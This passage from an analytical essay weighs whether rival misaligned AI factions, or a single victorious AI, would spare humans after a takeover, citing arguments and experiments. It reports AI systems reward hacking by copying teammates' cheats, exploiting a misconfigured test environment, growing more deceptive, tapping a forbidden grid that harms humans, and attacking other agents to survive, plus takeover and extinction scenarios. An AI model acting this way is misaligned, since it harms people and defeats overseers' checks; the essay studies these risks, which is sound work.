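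Finally, groups whose members help each other can defeat groups whose members do not. In one standard model, groups grow to at most *n* members and then split, and there are *m* groups in all. If selection is weak and splits are rare, helping spreads when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

With ten groups of up to 100 members, the benefit has to be more than 11 times the sacrifice. It has to be that large because selfish members do better than helpful ones inside each group.

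AIs might find this easier than animals do. In *AI and Evolution*, an online discussion of Hendrycks's paper, one reader suggests that helpful AIs could inspect each other's code and keep selfish ones out. They would also try to make their successors share their goals, so selfish AIs would rarely arise inside the group.

But a group gains nothing from supporting humans who do not contribute to it. Hendrycks therefore expects AI-only groups to do better than mixed ones. He adds that competition between groups can make their members more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

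### Kindness that reaches further than it pays

All four routes are about the effects of an action, whereas residual concern is a motive. The same reader of Hendrycks's paper points out that an action's effects can differ from its motive. Parents care about their children for the children's own sake, although this care also helps to spread the parents' genes. A babysitter who works only for money may help a stranger's child survive without caring about the child.

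Competition could produce AIs that really care about their partners, and some of that concern might extend to humans who could never repay it, just as people feel sympathy for animals that can do nothing for them. Another reader of the paper notes that some humans are trying to end factory farming, which does not obviously follow from Hendrycks's reasoning. The reader also suggests that AIs might learn to care about people while people are still useful and then keep caring out of inertia.

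Inertia would protect humans only if the AIs cared about them for their own sake. A commenter on Millidge's talk contrasts real friendship with habits that people keep because they are useful. Someone who puts on high heels quickly changes how they walk, and someone shown a better calendar may switch to it the same day. An AI whose kindness to humans was only a useful habit could drop it just as quickly once it stopped being useful.

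Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that competition often produces the deeper kind of concern. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page on their book's website, they write that even a second run of primate evolution might not reliably produce kindness or true friendship. Nobody can rerun primate evolution to check, and humans are only one example. But sympathy that extends beyond its original purpose seems the most plausible way for competition to create residual concern. Judging by the selection arithmetic, that concern could also last a long time if the AIs gave up very little for it.

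### Reasons to be decent without caring

A faction that did not care about humans might still treat them well if doing so helped it against its rivals. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of wolves that leave young baboons alone, probably because the baboons help them find rodents. Such relationships can also exist between far less equal partners. People could wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops.

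Early in a conflict, humans might be useful in the same way, as technicians or soldiers. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to use the law to make such cooperation last. They argue that humans and AIs are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and go to court, so that both sides profit from many small trades. This could reduce the chance of a takeover. But after a takeover, human courts could not enforce the contracts, and the trades would protect people only while they still had something worth buying.

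#### The fear of being next

Hanson offers a reason that does not require humans to be useful. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asks why the rest of society does not kill its retirees and take their savings. One reason is that the killers would then find it easier to agree on another victim, and any of them might be next. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees in a foreign country. These humans have no skills to sell, but they can live well if the law that keeps the peace among the robots also protects human property.

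*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that law works when a large majority commits itself to defending anyone under attack. To rob a minority, conspirators have to win over most of that majority before anyone reports them. Even if they succeed, they then live in a society where robbing minorities has worked, so they could be robbed next. These two risks deter conspirators whether or not they have human feelings.

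Even a slight fear of being robbed next would be enough to deter an AI faction from robbing humans. Suppose ten equal factions own everything except a billionth, which belongs to humans. If the factions divide the humans' share equally, each becomes richer by a billionth of what it already owns. A faction that expects to lose everything if it is the next victim should refuse to take part if the robbery raises its chance of being next by more than one in a billion.

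But the robbery might not raise that chance at all. The same post warns that an obvious line between two groups can make an attack look like a special case. Most people eat cows without worrying that their neighbors will eat them next, and the line between AIs and humans could be just as clear. Hanson advises integrating robots into human society, and the post suggests that many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures would blur the line. But after a takeover, the AIs would already have broken the law once by acting against humans, and warring factions would have no common law for humans to share. Hanson's argument fits a settled peace among many AIs much better than the war Christiano fears.

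#### Keeping promises to the weak

A faction might keep its promises to humans to convince other AIs that it was trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also on their book's website. They compare an AI to a used car salesman who cheats everybody except mechanics, because mechanics can tell whether a car works. Two AIs that understood each other's minds could likewise be honest with each other while lying to humans.

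They describe a simple version that their research institute, MIRI, worked out in 2014. A program called FairBot plays a prisoner's dilemma after reading the other program's code, and it cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Humans can't take part in such arrangements because they can't read an AI's mind well enough to know what it will do later.

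AIs that can inspect each other this well do not need to watch how a faction treats humans to judge whether it will keep its promises. Without such inspection, that treatment is some evidence of the faction's reliability, which gives it a reason to treat humans well. Humans might therefore be safer among AIs that do not fully understand one another, though such AIs would also find it harder to make peace.

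### When the reason ends with victory

These reasons depend on somebody being able to reward or punish the faction. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat exactly ten times. Cooperating can help a player in the early rounds because the other player may retaliate later. In the tenth round, nobody can retaliate, so a player who cares only about the score does better by cheating. A player who doesn't know which round is the last doesn't face this temptation, but a faction that has just defeated every rival may be quite sure that it is in the last round.

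Their main historical example is the treaties that European colonists made with Native Americans and broke once the tribes could no longer resist. In Bengal, the East India Company offered to help the army commander Mir Jafar become ruler, and soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. They acknowledge that Europeans mostly kept some of their treaties, and that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. But human victors may feel bound by honor, which an AI might lack.

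Victory therefore has opposite effects on people's safety, depending on why the AIs were sparing them:

| Why the AIs would spare humans | While factions compete | After one of them wins |
|---|---|---|
| They care slightly about humans | They may be unable to afford it | They can easily afford it |
| They need human help or fear other AIs | They spare humans while the reason lasts | They have no reason left |

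If no AI has any residual concern for humans, the original claim is backward, because only rivalry among the AIs protects people, and a unified order would end that rivalry. The factions would still need to be balanced and mostly at peace, since one that was losing a war might destroy the biosphere even if its allies objected.

Such a balance could last for some time. Millidge points out that an AI can be stronger than any single rival and still weaker than all of them together, so the others can combine against it. But if there were a 1% chance each year that one faction would win anyway, the balance would have about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Many people could live out their lives under it, but their distant descendants would almost certainly depend on whether the eventual winner cared about them.

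## Experiments on competition and restraint in present AI systems

Researchers have measured whether competition weakens some kinds of restraint that language models already have, such as honesty, sharing and refusing to cheat, and the results are mixed. They have not yet tested AIs that care slightly about humans in competition with AIs that do not.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 shoppers simulated by another language model chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch most shoppers preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments. They did the same with campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and with social media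 posts based on news articles.

The table gives the results for the variant with comments. GPT-4o judged whether each text was misleading. For speeches and posts, "misleading" meant only that the text contained a number not in the source.

| Contest | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
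| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases. The largest change in the paper's summary is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from about 17 misleading posts in 1,024 to about 49, for Qwen. One of Qwen's misleading posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. The summary also combines results from two models when it sets Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

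The increase occurred even though every prompt asked the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. El and Zou did not test prompts without this request, so we can't tell whether it limited the increase.

The effect also depended on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches still became about 18% more common on average, but election disinformation did not increase. The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56% of 925 choices.

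Training for approval can reduce honesty when the training does not reward it. This is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, because during training each model's drafts were compared only with each other. A seller with no competitors could train a model on shoppers' choices and get the same result.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and let them report the problem instead.

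Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred agents from using it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if the record did not label the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated if the record already marked it as accepted.

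Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Each agent saw what another had done and did something similar. This is imitation rather than selection, because nobody removed the honest agents or made copies of the cheaters, and the underlying models never changed. Imitation can change a population in a single round, whereas selection needs generations. If one AI faction won a battle by abandoning a city, its rivals' agents might copy the tactic long before selection had any effect.

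Imitation can also stop quickly. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. But when fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

These agents were teammates, so the experiments show how rule-breaking spreads, not how rivalry affects it. The pattern held for all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested and for two small open models, but not for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Some models therefore have a restraint that this kind of pressure does not overcome.

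### Populations that evolve

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether generosity could survive selection. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them decided how much to give to a partner, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could gain from giving only through its reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

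Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined in all five with GPT-4o, and did not reliably improve with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Small differences at the start may also have affected the outcome. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

When Vallinder and Hughes let agents pay to reduce a partner's wealth, the Claude agents did even better. The Gemini agents punished one another in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

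Selection may not explain all of this, because Claude might tend to write more generous strategies whenever it revises one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, described earlier, avoids this problem by comparing selection with random replacement. Its agents were 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. One market paid agents 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

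Over 25 rounds, accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10%, and the surviving prompts included lines such as "Silence is mandatory." In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. With random replacement, accuracy ended at 67%, so selection caused the fall to 10%. Agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, so accuracy fell even though nobody had selected against it. An AI's concern for humans could disappear in a similar way if it depended on careful reasoning that made the AI slower.

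But selection in this market was extremely strong. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in five rounds. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a large disadvantage removes a trait quickly, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to a concern that takes up a millionth of an AI's resources.

#### Small groups and large ones

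*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who used AI assistants and tended to copy whoever earned more. Three language models had written the assistants' strategies in advance, with instructions to serve the group for some strategies and to be selfish for others. The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the table, a welfare score of 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

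| Game | Users with cooperative assistants, groups of 4 | Users with cooperative assistants, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for something everyone shares | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation lasts longer in small groups because some small groups, by chance, consist entirely of cooperators and do so well that other users copy them. Cooperation might therefore last longer among a few AI factions than among many, though it would benefit the factions and not necessarily humans.

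The players could not talk, recognize one another or punish specific players, though AI factions presumably could. The competition also changed which instructions people gave their assistants but did not change the models themselves.

### Training models against each other

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models to maximize their own rewards in two-player games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated some of the time at first but became greedy as training went on. Every model family the researchers tested ended up greedy.

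In another game, two players divided coins that were worth ten times as much to one as to the other. Because the roles changed from round to round, they did best overall if the player who valued the coins more took them all. The trained models told each other honestly how much they valued the coins, and then each tried to take everything.

Piche and colleagues got a different result by changing what the training rewarded. Their method encourages a model to help its partner when the model itself has recently done well, and to hold back when it has done badly. The resulting models mostly cooperated with each other and punished greed.

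| First player | Second player | First player's average reward | Second player's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

When researchers trained a new model to play against one that reciprocated, the new model learned to cooperate because it could not gain by cheating. Whether competition makes models greedy therefore depends on how developers train them and on whether their opponents punish greed.

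The last row is less encouraging for humans. The reciprocal models exploited partners that always cooperated, and humans would be in a similar position after an AI takeover. The method also failed in two of eight runs and did not work on a model from another family.

Models can also become dishonest by rewriting their own strategies. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another and revised their approach after each contest. Across 50 scenarios and six models, the agents grew more deceptive, and some came to deny it.

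### Harming others to survive

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question of slack. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could share a battery or tap a grid that supplied human hospitals and homes. The prompt said that tapping the grid was forbidden and directly harmed humans. When power was scarce, all four could still survive by dividing the battery equally, and when it was abundant, each started with enough to survive.

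Five of the eleven models behaved significantly differently when power was scarce. Qwen-2.5-72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per game under scarcity and 19.7 times under abundance. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never did so in either condition. Scarcity therefore made some models more harmful, but Qwen still did harm under abundance, when it didn't need the extra power.

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave Qwen messages describing guilt after it tapped the grid and satisfaction after it helped another agent. Under scarcity, the share of turns in which its agents tapped the grid fell from 60% to 13%. It is hard to say how much of the drop was restraint and how much was the model playing the part the messages suggested.

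*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a world where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. The percentages and their spread are consistent with only six trials per condition, so the exact rates are unreliable.

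The kind of competition matters as well. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents competed to survive. When all of them survived and competed for mates instead, they never attacked. This resembles the finding that, in human wars, the danger to civilians depended heavily on whether harming them helped the attacker.

Simulated wars would be a closer match for premise 2, which says that a faction loses ground by acting on its concern, but most have not measured this. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), earlier simulations measured whether models escalated or cooperated, and no known simulation assessed the legal and moral risks of the targets that models chose. The paper adapts a 2024 war simulation to assess those risks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), like the earlier simulations, covers escalation,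 as well as the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

Escalation is a poor measure of concern for civilians. A model can escalate by bombing a remote missile base, or avoid escalation while a blockade starves a city. A better test would run the same simulated war with the model winning in some versions and losing in others, and count how many civilians its choices endangered in each.

### What happens when the rival is gone

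These studies mostly test whether pressure or competition weakens a restraint that a model already has. They do not test a weak concern for human survival. A rule against cheating on a programming test is different from a preference for people to stay alive, and Mohammadi and Yavari worded the rule in their prompt so strongly that obeying it may have required no concern for anyone. None of the evolving agents reproduced on their own.

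The experiments also don't test how an AI behaves after a rival disappears, and the hope that a winner will be kind to humans depends on that behavior. Mohammadi and Yavari compared scarcity with abundance in separate games, so no agent went from one to the other.

Researchers could test this with a model that runs a simulated power company. A town depends on the company for a small share of its output, and supplying the town slows the company's growth. They would first check that the model supplies the town when it has no rival and the share is tiny. Then they would compare four versions of the simulation:

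- The company never has a rival.
- It has a rival throughout, and the larger company will eventually take over the smaller one.
- It has the same rival until halfway through, when the rival goes bankrupt and nobody can replace it.
- It never has a rival, but a drought makes power scarce for the first half.

In the second half, the company would have the same resources in every version. Suppose the model supplies the town 90% of the time when it never has a rival and 30% of the time when it always has one. If the figure returns to about 90% after the rival goes bankrupt, the model kept its concern but had stopped acting on it. If it stays near 30%, competition has had a more lasting effect. The drought would show whether rivalry caused this or whether any long record of neglecting the town would have done the same. The second explanation is plausible because some models in the investment experiments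 described earlier continued a pattern of decisions they had inherited.

This would test only how a model behaves within one simulation. To find out whether competition changes the model itself, researchers could train some copies against a rival and others alone, then put each copy in sole charge of the town's power. To test the effect of selection, they could replace losing companies' prompts with altered copies of the winners' prompts, and compare the results with runs in which prompts are replaced at random. They could also have a model write instructions for its successor, with a rival able to read them in some runs, and check whether the instructions leave out the town.

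A model might still supply the town because it recognized a test or because merciful victors often fare well in stories. GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt called its situation a game, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different descriptions of the stakes.

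## Whether a secure, unchallenged AI would act on a weak concern

No experiment has yet tracked an AI as it went from competing with rivals to being secure from them, so the hope that a winner would be kind to humans depends on argument and on human history. Premise 4 is that a unified order has no rival to lose ground to, and premise 5 is that it would therefore act on its concern for humans. Critics mostly argue that premise 5 does not follow from premise 4.

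### What slack does

Slack is what an agent has left after spending what it must to survive competition. If an AI controls *R* units of resources and must put *S* of them into growth and defense to keep its position, its slack is *R* − *S*. A strong rival can push *S* up to *R*, because the AI has to match every factory the rival builds. Without a rival, *S* might fall to the small amount needed to guard against accidents and rebels.

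Slack lets an AI do more things safely, but it doesn't change which of them the AI wants to do. In the earlier example, an AI with an equal rival needed a concern of about 2% to spare humans, while an AI without one needed only about a billionth. An AI whose concern lies between those figures would start sparing people once its rival was gone, but an AI with no concern would behave as before.

Hanson gives a human example on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks people have drifted back over the last few centuries toward the attitudes of foragers, whose norms required sharing and forbade threats and bragging. Wealth, health and peace have made us "unusually willing and able" to indulge these moral preferences. Slack explains why we are able, and Hanson attributes our willingness to our DNA, which makes forager attitudes feel more natural than those of farmers.

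Slack therefore let people act on a preference they already had. A secure AI would likewise act on whatever preferences its training had given it, which might be to treat humans kindly or to collect computer hardware. Even in the human case, Hanson expects values that drift without strong selection to harm our civilization eventually.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a claim made by some people who want faster AI development, that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight, since the Earth takes up that share of the sky as seen from the Sun. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's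 $170 billion is $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI won't necessarily spare the sunlight just because the loss would be so small, any more than Arnault will give you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

Trade would not help humans much. Arnault might be willing to pay $77 for an Oreo, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. An AI could probably also produce more with the Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it.

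Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his gifts at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. A guess that such a rich man would spare a little for the poor would therefore have been right. Another reader noted that Arnault could not give $77 to everybody who might ask. That would take more than $600 billion, whereas humanity needs only one Earth.

In a follow-up, Yudkowsky says his point is narrower than these objections assume. He is talking about a goal in which the rich party has "no interest", and he agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that the size of the solar system alone protects people, but not the claim that an AI with a weak wish for humans to live would leave the hole. Yudkowsky has other arguments against expecting such a wish.

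He adds that if an AI did care about humans, the solar system would not need to be large. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. This is true of an AI that cares a lot, but suppose an AI cared only enough to set aside a millionth of its resources for humans. If it had only as much power as people use today, that would be far too little, because 800 gigawatts is 4% of the total. After it had enclosed the Sun, it could easily spare 800 gigawatts, which is only two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. More power could therefore determine whether an AI that cares slightly provides for humans, though it would matter little for one that cares deeply and not at all for one that doesn't care.

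### Whether a maximizer has anything to spare

An AI that wants as much of something as possible has a use for every unit of energy, so in one sense it never has any to spare. If it built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun and left a hole to let sunlight reach Earth, it would do slightly worse at everything else it wanted.

Yudkowsky expects AIs to be like this because developers train them on ever harder problems. His example is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1-preview model in 2024. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. He also points to the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn even when it is winning easily.

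Stockfish aims only to win, so it never gives a pawn away. If a programmer also gave it a slight preference for keeping both knights, it would protect a knight whenever doing so hardly reduced its chance of winning. It would still be a maximizer with no moves to waste. The table shows the same reasoning for an AI that has surrounded the Sun.

| What the AI wants | Does it leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight? |
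|---|---|
| Only paper clips | No, however rich it is |
| Paper clips, with human survival worth a millionth of all the clips it could make | Yes |
| Paper clips, with a rule against killing | Only if the rule also forbids letting people freeze |
| A few gigawatts of power and nothing more | Yes, because it never builds the shell |

In the second row, the AI gives up 4.5 ten-billionths of its paper clips and gets something it values about 2,200 times as much. Yudkowsky expects that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one will always benefit from more energy, and that this is enough to make the AI build the shell. He is probably right about the shell, but the AI would still weigh its other wants before deciding where to leave holes in it.

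The AI in the last row looks the safest, but it may not stay that way. Yudkowsky points out that the easiest way for a lazy AI to get something done might be to build a hard-working AI to do it. If people are alive only because no AI has bothered to use the Earth, a successor could kill them even if no AI had changed its mind about humans. An AI that wanted humans to live would have a reason to make its successor want that too.

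One reader of the essay distinguishes caring a little from caring enough. An AI might be willing to give up a little to keep people alive. But once its industry has begun to take the Earth apart, people's air, food and shelter have to be manufactured, and providing them takes more than a little. This would be a serious problem for an AI that had to provide for people out of its early resources. It is less serious if the AI can protect people by delaying its expansion, because then most of what it gives up comes out of its much larger future resources.

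### Other uses for the Earth

A weak wish to spare humans might have to compete with other weak wishes. Another reader imagines GPT-100, a distant successor of today's models, explaining why it won't spare the Earth. If humans got an Earth, it says, all the GPT-99s would want one too, and then all the GPT-98s. It would rather simulate humans as they were in 1999, because the simulation would take up less room and be more useful for research.

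The number of claimants matters most when the AI sets aside very little. With a millionth of the Sun's output, it could give about 2,200 groups as much light as the Earth gets now. With a billionth, it could do this for only two. Humans would have an advantage over most other groups because they already exist. The AI would have to decide what happens to them, while it could ignore planets that haven't been built yet.

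In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says people are safe if an AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy the puppets it could make out of their atoms. But an AI that wanted both could keep the people and make the puppets out of other matter. Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, weighs roughly two billion times as much as all the human bodies on Earth, which total about 400 million tonnes.

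A secure, unchallenged AI would have to choose between living people and puppets only if both satisfied the same wish. In that case, once it had the puppets, keeping people alive would add nothing, and even a tiny gain from using their planet would be a reason to get rid of them. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this replacement, and no amount of extra matter or energy would prevent it.

### The wish to dominate

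Security would also let an AI act on its cruel wishes. A dictator with no rivals is free to build hospitals, but he is also free to humiliate people because he enjoys it. During a war, tormenting humans would use resources that a faction needed for fighting, so rivalry would hold back a weak cruelty just as it holds back a weak kindness. If an AI had a little of both and the cruelty was stronger, people would be better off while it was occupied with its rivals. A rule against killing wouldn't help them, since the AI could still keep them alive in misery.

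In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader complains that people who expect AIs to keep humans alive rarely also mention outcomes worse than death. The complaint is fair, although there is some reason to think AIs would be less inclined to cruelty than human rulers. The human love of power probably developed among animals that competed for rank and mates. AIs have no such history, but they do learn from the writing of people who have it.

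Redwood Research considers the related danger that an AI might actively want to kill people or change them so much that they are effectively dead. It gives about an 8% chance that this leads to many deaths after a takeover, and a 4% chance that it leads to extinction. These figures are low partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably come to want something less specific than a particular fate for the humans alive today. The same reasoning also makes lasting kindness toward those humans less likely.

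### Jobs too small to bother with

Redwood Research worries that AIs might sincerely hold a tiny priority and still fail to act on it, as a person can honestly intend to return a neighbor's ladder and still have it six years later.

Redwood Research finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to keep humans alive and never get around to doing so. People usually neglect small tasks because they are short of attention, but a secure AI could run millions of copies of itself and assign one to the job. An AI that could organize a massive industrial expansion might well be better than people at small tasks too.

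The neighbor can wait for the ladder, but if an AI's industry is heating the planet, somebody has to notice and start building shelters within months or years. An AI that checked every plan against a rule would be more reliable than one with a weak preference, because nobody would have to remember to schedule the check.

### Impatience

Suppose an AI discounts the future by 5% a year, as a human investor might. Delaying all its plans by a month would then reduce their value by about 0.4%. If concern for humans makes up one millionth of what it values, it would accept that delay for their sake only if it discounted the future by less than about 0.0012% a year. An AI that patient would care at least half as much about a paper clip made 58,000 years from now as about one made today.

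This seriously weakens premise 5, because an ordinary human level of impatience is enough to override a weak concern, whether or not the AI has rivals. Nobody knows how patient a misaligned AI would be. Today's models learn from tasks that end within hours or days, so a preference for quick results would not be surprising.

Redwood Research points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An AI that wants results soon has less to gain from a long struggle for power and more reason to accept a deal with humans. An impatient AI could also protect some people without delaying anything, by using a small part of its industry. But a millionth of the power people use today is only 20 megawatts, enough to grow food under lamps for about 2,000 people. An AI with a rule against letting people die would wait as long as necessary, but one that was both impatient and only slightly concerned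 might save those 2,000 and let everybody else die.

### A ruler that never feels safe

An AI might have no rivals and not know it. Someone could be training another AI in a hidden laboratory, or there could be aliens. An AI that suspects either may act almost as if the war were still going on.

Suppose the AI assigns probability *q* to the existence of a hidden, equal rival, and sparing people would lower its chance of beating that rival from 50% to 49%. If there is no rival, it wins either way. It will then spare people only if its concern for humans is at least about *q*/100. With a concern of one millionth, it spares them only if it thinks the chance of a hidden rival is below one in ten thousand. If it puts that chance at 1%, its concern must be a hundred times stronger.

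These numbers fit a secret laboratory much better than aliens, because a month's delay would hardly affect a war with a civilization millions of light-years away. An AI could eventually search the whole Earth for laboratories. But people would have to survive until it finished, and during that time it might also see them as a threat. Redwood Research notes that an AI without total dominance could improve its chance of keeping power by killing most people.

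Fear of aliens it has not yet met could also lead an AI to spare humans. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that an AI might need millions of years to be sure that it had no equals. Until then, sparing the species that created it would take few resources and show that it does not betray its partners. Someone else replied that the aliens might not count killing humans as betrayal, since humans would cooperate whatever the AI did and could not punish it. This fear might protect humans even if premise 1 is false and the AI has no concern for them, but their survival would then depend on the AI's guesses about how aliens would judge it.

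### Published forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, has an ending in which an AI kills people after the rivalry between AIs has stopped. The United States and China race to build more powerful AIs, and each side's leading AI turns out to be misaligned. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor, which both governments believe will enforce the treaty. For a few months, the successor builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. When people become too much of an obstacle, it kills them with biological weapons and stores scans of their brains. It later keeps human-like creatures that it has bred to approve of everything it does.

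This story illustrates what could happen if premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false, though as fiction it can't show how likely such an outcome is. The joint successor has no rivals and could spare humanity by giving up very little, but in the story it wants other things. Its human-like creatures also illustrate a wish that puppets can satisfy as well as people can.

Redwood Research is more hopeful, estimating a roughly 70% chance that a small motivation to keep humans alive exists and is enough. Even so, it expects about half of all people to die after a takeover. The table shows the causes of these deaths.

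| Cause of death | Estimate for deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or transform people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% |

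Together these give roughly a 25% chance that everybody dies. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds another quarter of humanity to the expected deaths.

A unified order would not reduce some of these dangers. If competition among AIs were the only thing that could stop a small motivation from being enough, guaranteeing a unified order would raise that 70% to 85%, which is Redwood Research's estimate of the chance that the motivation exists at all. Impatience and neglect are also obstacles, so the gain would be smaller. But the 70% is an average over worlds with one AI order and worlds with warring AIs, so the difference between the two could still be larger than 15 percentage points.

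John Clark Levin wrote a reply to these estimates and expects the outcome to be much closer to all or nothing:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny number of people surviving in something like a zoo
- 8% for a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for it killing fewer than 1%

These figures include futures with no takeover. If a takeover does happen, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

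He doubts that an AI would let billions of people die as a side effect of industry and then keep the rest alive. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks defenses tend to fail all at once. Hospitals and armies can keep deaths low for a long time, but when they collapse, deaths can rise very quickly. For comparison, he notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board.

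The comparison with airliners is weak because an AI with a slight concern for humans, unlike a crash, would have a preference about how many people survive. Levin's point about resistance is better. It suggests that an AI would need to disarm people before its industry began to threaten them, and that it could do so without killing everyone only if it was far more powerful than they were. His disagreement with Redwood Research may also be partly about definitions, since Levin groups the survival of a few thousand people in a shelter with extinction and Redwood Research does not.

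He also doubts that a rogue AI would be rational enough to weigh human lives against galaxies. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. If so, we can learn little about what a secure AI would do by calculating what resources it could spare.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

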